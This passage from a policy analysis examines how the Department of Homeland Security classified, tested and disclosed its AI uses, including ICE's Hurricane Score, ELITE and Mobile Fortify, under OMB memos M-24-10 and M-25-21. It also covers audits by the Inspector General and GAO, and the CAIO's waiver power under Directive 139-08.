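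CBP started using another social media search tool, NexisXplore, on January 1, 2025, according to *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, DHS's entry for it in the 2025 inventory. The entry classes the tool as high-impact, the category that replaced rights- and safety-impacting AI, and lists testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring and training as still in progress. M-24-10 was in force when CBP started using the tool. If CBP had classed it as rights-impacting, as it did Babel, the memo would have required CBP to complete the testing and impact assessment first. The entry does not indicate that NexisXplore replaced either of the older tools.

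### Hurricane Score

DHS published more about its review of ICE's Hurricane Score than about any other covered use. ICE built the model itself and had used it since February 2019. It covered people whom ICE had released but still monitored through the Intensive Supervision Appearance Program. The Advocates for Human Rights put the number of immigrants in the program at nearly 200,000.

DHS's *Hurricane Score*, the tool's entry in the 2025 inventory, describes a statistical model that ICE trained on closed cases from the program to find patterns that had preceded absconding. When an officer or analyst reviewed an open case, they entered what ICE already knew about the person, and the model returned a score from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning the highest estimated risk. Officers could consider the score when deciding whether to tighten or relax the person's supervision, including the monitoring technology.

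Fortune (2024), citing a letter that Hysen sent to the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law, reported that the inputs included how many times a person had violated the program's rules, how long they had been in the program, and whether they had a travel document.

Because Hysen classified the score as rights-impacting, ICE had to bring it into compliance by December 1 or shut it down. The department's review found that ICE, which had been using the score for more than five years, was not testing it sufficiently for bias. Hysen's team then worked with ICE on a new test, which compared scores with whether people had absconded and checked whether accuracy varied meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin. Hysen reports that the test showed no demographic bias and that ICE would keep repeating it. On that basis, he concluded that the score met all of the memo's requirements.

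This is the clearest case of the memo leading DHS to do something useful. The review found a gap, and the department filled it before the deadline.

But outsiders can't check the result, because Hysen's account gives only one sentence on the method and one on the finding. It doesn't give the number of cases, the period they came from, the accuracy for any group, or how large a difference would have counted as meaningful. It doesn't mention race, which OMB gave as an example of a protected trait. It also doesn't explain what "accuracy" means for a five-point score. It could mean that people with a 5 absconded equally often in every group, or that scores above some cut-off were wrong equally often in every group.

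The choice of measure can change the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool flags likely absconders in two groups of 1,000 people, and that 200 people in each group really do abscond. In the first group, the tool wrongly flags 100 of the 800 people who would have complied, but misses no absconders. In the second, it misses 100 absconders but wrongly flags nobody. The tool is 90 percent accurate for both groups, yet only people in the first group face stricter supervision for no reason. Hysen's description does not rule out a pattern like this.

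The score may also affect the outcomes. If officers supervise people with high scores more closely, some who would have left may stay, and ICE may notice more violations by others in that group. Comparing scores with outcomes then partly measures ICE's response to the score. A good test can correct for this, but Hysen doesn't mention any correction.

In its 2025 entry, DHS lists sex and age as the demographic variables and marks testing, the impact assessment and monitoring as complete, but includes no results. It names the CAIO as the independent reviewer. This satisfies OMB's rule, which barred only reviewers who had been directly involved in developing the system. But in 2024 the CAIO's team had helped run the bias test that the CAIO then relied on. DHS also states that law, operational limits or government-wide guidance prevented people from appealing, but doesn't specify which.

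Just Security points out that Hysen's explanation addressed only bias, although the 2024 inventory also listed the risks of wrongly high scores and unrepresentative training data. For those risks, ICE said only in general terms that it would use error analysis and monitoring to find problems and fix them if necessary.

In July 2026 DHS listed Hurricane Score as retired. FedScoop reports no official reason. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that it hadn't helped ICE as the agency intended. If she is right, the score's overall accuracy was the more important missing figure, because a score that predicts equally badly for every group would still pass the bias test Hysen described.

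## Outside checks, and the rules that replaced the memo

About six weeks after Hysen published his account of how DHS had complied, the department's Inspector General released a much less favorable audit. It came out on January 30, 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*, and examined whether DHS had developed and implemented policies to govern its AI.

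### The Inspector General's audit

The Inspector General credited DHS with issuing AI guidance, appointing a CAIO, and setting up a task force and working groups. The main criticism was that DHS had adopted an AI strategy in 2020 but never wrote a plan for carrying it out, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds*. DHS therefore had no good way to report progress toward the strategy's goals.

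The findings on privacy and civil rights are more worrying. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* describes two oversight offices that were short of resources. The Privacy Office had no formal process for deciding which programs needed privacy compliance reviews or for checking that staff finished them. An internal check in 2024 found several incomplete reviews, including some on generative AI tools. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties had drafted but not finalized a framework for assessing AI risks, and had no formal process for ongoing AI oversight.

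Hysen had relied on both offices to review every finding about which uses the memo covered. The two accounts don't strictly conflict, since a stretched office can still review several dozen findings before a deadline and then have no staff left to follow up. But the civil rights office was apparently reviewing findings without a finished method, which makes the quality of its review harder to trust.

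The Inspector General also found that DHS had no formal process for validating the data in its AI reports and little evidence to support its view that its AI was consistent with federal requirements. The audit found 66 AI uses that DHS had included on its internal list but left off its public one without formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

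If those 66 date from 2023, when the public inventory had 67 entries, the public was seeing only about half of DHS's AI. In that case, Hysen's search for missed uses and the decision to disclose the sensitive ones would have fixed much of the problem by December 2024. The weak validation matters more for Hysen's account, because its compliance figures started with what each DHS agency reported about itself.

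The Inspector General made 20 recommendations, and DHS agreed with all of them. They included:

- updating the AI strategy, a job for the department's AI task force
- writing a risk management framework, a job for its AI Policy Working Group
- tracking which privacy reviews were due and whether staff had completed them
- finalizing the civil rights framework and finding the resources to use it
- making DHS's agencies follow the department's process for identifying and tracking AI

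DHS has done at least some of this work. It reported in its 2025 compliance plan that it had created a risk management framework, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). That sounds like the framework the Inspector General wanted, but FedScoop doesn't report whether the Inspector General closed that recommendation. None of these accounts lists any of the 20 recommendations as closed.

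### GAO's earlier findings on the inventory

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) began criticizing the DHS inventory before M-24-10 was issued. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that only five of the 20 agencies with AI uses had given comprehensive information about each use, and it recommended that DHS add the missing information. DHS responded in March 2024 by sending its 2023 inventory, but GAO found that it still had gaps.

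GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a narrower review published that February, covered DHS's use of AI for cybersecurity. The inventory listed two such uses, but DHS officials told GAO that one wasn't AI. DHS reviewed entries before publishing them but acknowledged that it didn't check whether they were AI.

GAO then assessed the remaining tool, which detects personal information in cybersecurity reports so that DHS doesn't share it unnecessarily. DHS had fully carried out four of 11 practices for managing AI and partly carried out five others. It had not documented the sources of the data used to develop the tool or assessed whether the data was reliable.

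GAO has since closed all eight of that report's recommendations as implemented. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS that runs the tool, now tracks the tool's rate of false detections and has documented its data sources. DHS issued inventory guidance in October 2024 that makes one manager in each agency responsible for accuracy. That manager consults technical staff about whether a use belongs in the inventory, and a department-wide lead checks the submissions.

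This looks a lot like the formal validation process that the Inspector General found missing three months later. The most likely explanation is that the auditors had gathered most of their evidence before October. They may also have wanted to see the process working, whereas GAO accepted the written guidance.

The older recommendation to complete the inventory stayed open much longer, even after DHS greatly expanded the inventory in December 2024. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025), a letter to DHS dated July 28, 2025, lists it with two other unfinished AI recommendations. One of those was for DHS to plan how each AI application would meet President Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI, or to retire the application.

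### What M-25-21 changed

By then DHS was working under different rules. M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025, kept much of the structure of M-24-10. Agencies still had CAIOs, public inventories and compliance plans. OMB still presumed that certain uses were risky, and a CAIO could still determine that a particular one was not. The main differences for DHS were these:

| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
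|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Deadline for tools in use | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |
| Gaps between demographic groups | Test for them and reduce harmful ones | Include data on protected classes and plans for negative effects in the impact assessment |
| Trial uses | Exempt while evaluating a purchase or running required tests | Exempt if limited in scale and duration, with the practices "applied where practicable" |

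EconoTimes notes that OMB no longer explicitly requires agencies to assess whether a tool performs worse for some demographic groups. This is probably the most important loss. An agency could still check for such gaps as part of an impact assessment. But ICE tested the Hurricane Score for bias after five years of use because M-24-10 set a deadline, and an agency in the same position now has more room to skip the test.

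OMB loosened some rules but kept the "principal basis" test, which FedScoop reports agencies must apply whether or not a human oversees the decision. DHS therefore can't take a tool out of the category just by adding a person at the end of the process, and has to argue that the person doesn't rely much on the tool.

DHS's 2025 compliance plan describes how the department would handle waivers. The CAIO consults the senior AI official in the agency concerned, along with others, and documents the decision with a risk assessment of the AI system in its context. DHS promised to track waivers in its inventory and reconsider them every year, but did not disclose whether it had issued any. The plan names Antoine McCord as CAIO. He was also the chief information officer, so one person still held both posts after the change of administration. Unlike the 2024 plan, the 2025 plan lists obstacles to using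 AI, citing the department's data and information technology.

The AI Governance Board is much harder to trace. FedScoop's account of the plan mentions officials who decide on waivers but no DHS board. The Transportation Department's plan from the same round refers to meetings of its own board, so at least one such board outlived M-24-10. It is unclear whether DHS's board kept meeting or had any part in the decisions that follow.

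### The January 2026 inventory

DHS published its next inventory on January 28, 2026. Law enforcement was the department's most common use of AI, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop's figures add up to 205 active uses, up from 158 in December 2024. ICE had added 25 since the previous summer.

DHS classified 51 of the active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. The other 46 were on OMB's list of presumed risks, but DHS determined that they didn't meet the definition of high-impact. DHS therefore excluded nearly half of the 97 candidates for the high-impact label, compared with about two in five under M-24-10. For most of the 46, its reason was that the technology only supports a decision.

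One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool the technology company Palantir developed for ICE. According to DHS, it uses generative AI to extract addresses from records such as rap sheets and warrants, and officers check the leads before acting. DHS concluded that "normalized address data" is not a principal basis for any decision.

*From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) contrasts this with what the news site 404 Media found in internal ICE documents. According to those documents, ELITE fills maps with potential deportation targets, produces dossiers on them and scores how confident ICE can be in each person's current address. The paper also cites later reporting and sworn testimony from officers that ICE uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas.

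Both descriptions could be accurate if the AI only extracts the addresses and ordinary software draws the map. Even so, DHS's conclusion is hard to accept. An officer can easily check that an address matches the one in a warrant, but confirming that the person still lives there takes effort, and a mistake could bring officers to a stranger's door. If ICE chooses neighborhoods by where the addresses cluster, the output looks very much like a principal basis for going there.

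DHS did agree that Mobile Fortify was high-impact. Officers use this phone app to identify people by comparing faces and fingerprints with government records. Froude describes agents using it to photograph protesters and observers without their permission. ICE began using the app on May 20, 2025. Eight months later, ICE was still working on the impact assessment and had no finished monitoring protocols, no fail-safe and no way for people to appeal.

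M-25-21 gave ICE until April 3, 2026, to comply, so ICE didn't have to switch the app off in January. If ICE had classed the app as rights-impacting under M-24-10, it would have had to complete the assessment before using the app on anyone.

DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment on the inventory. Varoon Mathur, who had advised OMB on AI, found the classifications and the missing safeguards "jarring to see."

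GAO was apparently satisfied on a much smaller question, whether the inventory contained the required information. EconoTimes reports that in February 2026 GAO found that information in the January inventory, which presumably settled the 2023 recommendation. But an agency can validly answer "in progress" when asked whether it has assessed a tool's impact, so an inventory entry could be complete even if the safeguards were not.

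This format gives readers little information about even a finished safeguard. In the later version of its Mobile Fortify entry, ICE answers the question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but gives no results. A reader could not tell from an entry marked "testing complete" whether the app misidentified one person in 10,000 or one in 20.

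ICE also states that it doesn't own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates. Its entry therefore can't show how well the models work on photos that officers take in the street.

### The July 2026 update

OMB had told agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that didn't meet the practices by April 3. That date passed without a public update from DHS. FedScoop reported in July that DHS had posted a revised inventory with most of the risk management answers filled in. EconoTimes dates the revision June 12, so DHS may have finished it about a month before FedScoop's report.

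Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, asked what had been happening with these tools between April and July. DHS may have finished the work on time and only published it late, or it may have kept using tools that OMB had told it to stop using. The revised entries don't show which happened, and DHS did not respond to FedScoop before publication.

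Some of the other changes are difficult to explain:

- **Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity** (CBP) went from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not." CBP gave no reason and erased the safeguard answers it had already filled in.
- **Consular Consolidated Database** (USCIS) got the same downgrade, with a reason. DHS described it as an advanced search function for visa data, though it also uses face recognition to detect fraud.
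- **License Plate Capture and Analysis** (ICE) went back to being a pilot, after DHS had listed it as operational since September 2025. ICE deleted every safeguard answer, all of which had read "in progress."
- **Answer Engine** (TSA), a screening tool, moved up to high-impact. It went live on June 11, and DHS marked the appeal process as not applicable.
- **AskTSA**, which helped staff sort travelers' questions, disappeared from the list without explanation.

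The license plate tool is the most troubling of these. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices only if they are limited, and ICE did not say how this one had become smaller or shorter. The new label may have been a substitute for finishing the safeguards. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected most to the CBP downgrade, because CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it." OMB doesn't require the practices for downgraded uses, so CBP could stop applying them, but that didn't justify removing the record of what it had done.

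ICE's entry for its real-time translation service has improved and now lists the vendor, the risks and the steps ICE took to reduce them. Bowman called it "what a good disclosure looks like." The entry also gives a start date of June 2025, although the January inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed. ICE had been using a high-impact tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the public inventory showed it was in use. This may well be the translation tool that DHS had placed outside the rules in 2024, when ICE was still developing it.

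Anex-Ries and Bowman both gave DHS some credit for updating the list during the year. But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. That criticism seems fair for ICE's license plate tool and CBP's downgraded one. Agencies can delete answers from the inventory without explanation, which makes it a poor way to hold them to those answers.

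### Directive 139-08 and its waiver

DHS also issued its own rules in January 2025. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* describes these rules, Directive 139-08, as the department's latest policy on using and buying AI. According to CDO Magazine, the uses it bans include improper profiling or discrimination, retaliation against people for exercising constitutional rights, and unlawful or improper large-scale surveillance. The bans also apply to DHS's intelligence staff, whose tools M-24-10 largely did not cover.

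A revised version of DHS's AI policy took effect in September 2026. It is mostly in line with the original, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). DHS kept its ban on improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals" and on improper predictions of people's emotions or future behavior. It removed or edited language about equity and underserved communities. The chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, but now must ensure only that it "complies" with them.

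DHS also added a requirement to share its custom AI code and models within the department and with other agencies. Bowman thought this could increase transparency, but worried that one agency would adopt a model that DHS had reviewed for another agency's purpose.

Critics were most alarmed by the CAIO's new power to waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions. Under M-24-10, a CAIO could waive only particular safeguards for a particular use, had to show that those safeguards would cause extra risk or serious disruption, and had to tell OMB and recertify the waiver every year. Bowman points out that a waiver under the directive never expires, that the CAIO need not tell Congress or the public about it, and that neither the privacy office nor the civil rights office reviews it independently.

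The directive sets one limit on waivers, which must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy." Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center called this "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through" and expected that any competent CAIO could write a justification that met the requirement.

The CAIO's waiver power is somewhat more limited than that suggests. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so the CAIO can't use the directive to excuse a high-impact tool from OMB's minimum practices. A waiver also can't make illegal discrimination legal. The CAIO can waive only the prohibitions DHS added beyond those outside rules. But those were the most important part of the directive, since the rest would bind DHS anyway. It is also strange to allow waivers of a ban on *improper* surveillance, since proper surveillance wouldn't need a waiver.

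The question could soon arise in practice. In September 2026 ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and identify potential crime and fraud in advance. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that ICE's information technology office would check any AI in the contract against the directive. If the office found that the work broke the ban on large-scale monitoring, the CAIO could still waive the ban unless a law, a regulation or OMB policy prevented it.
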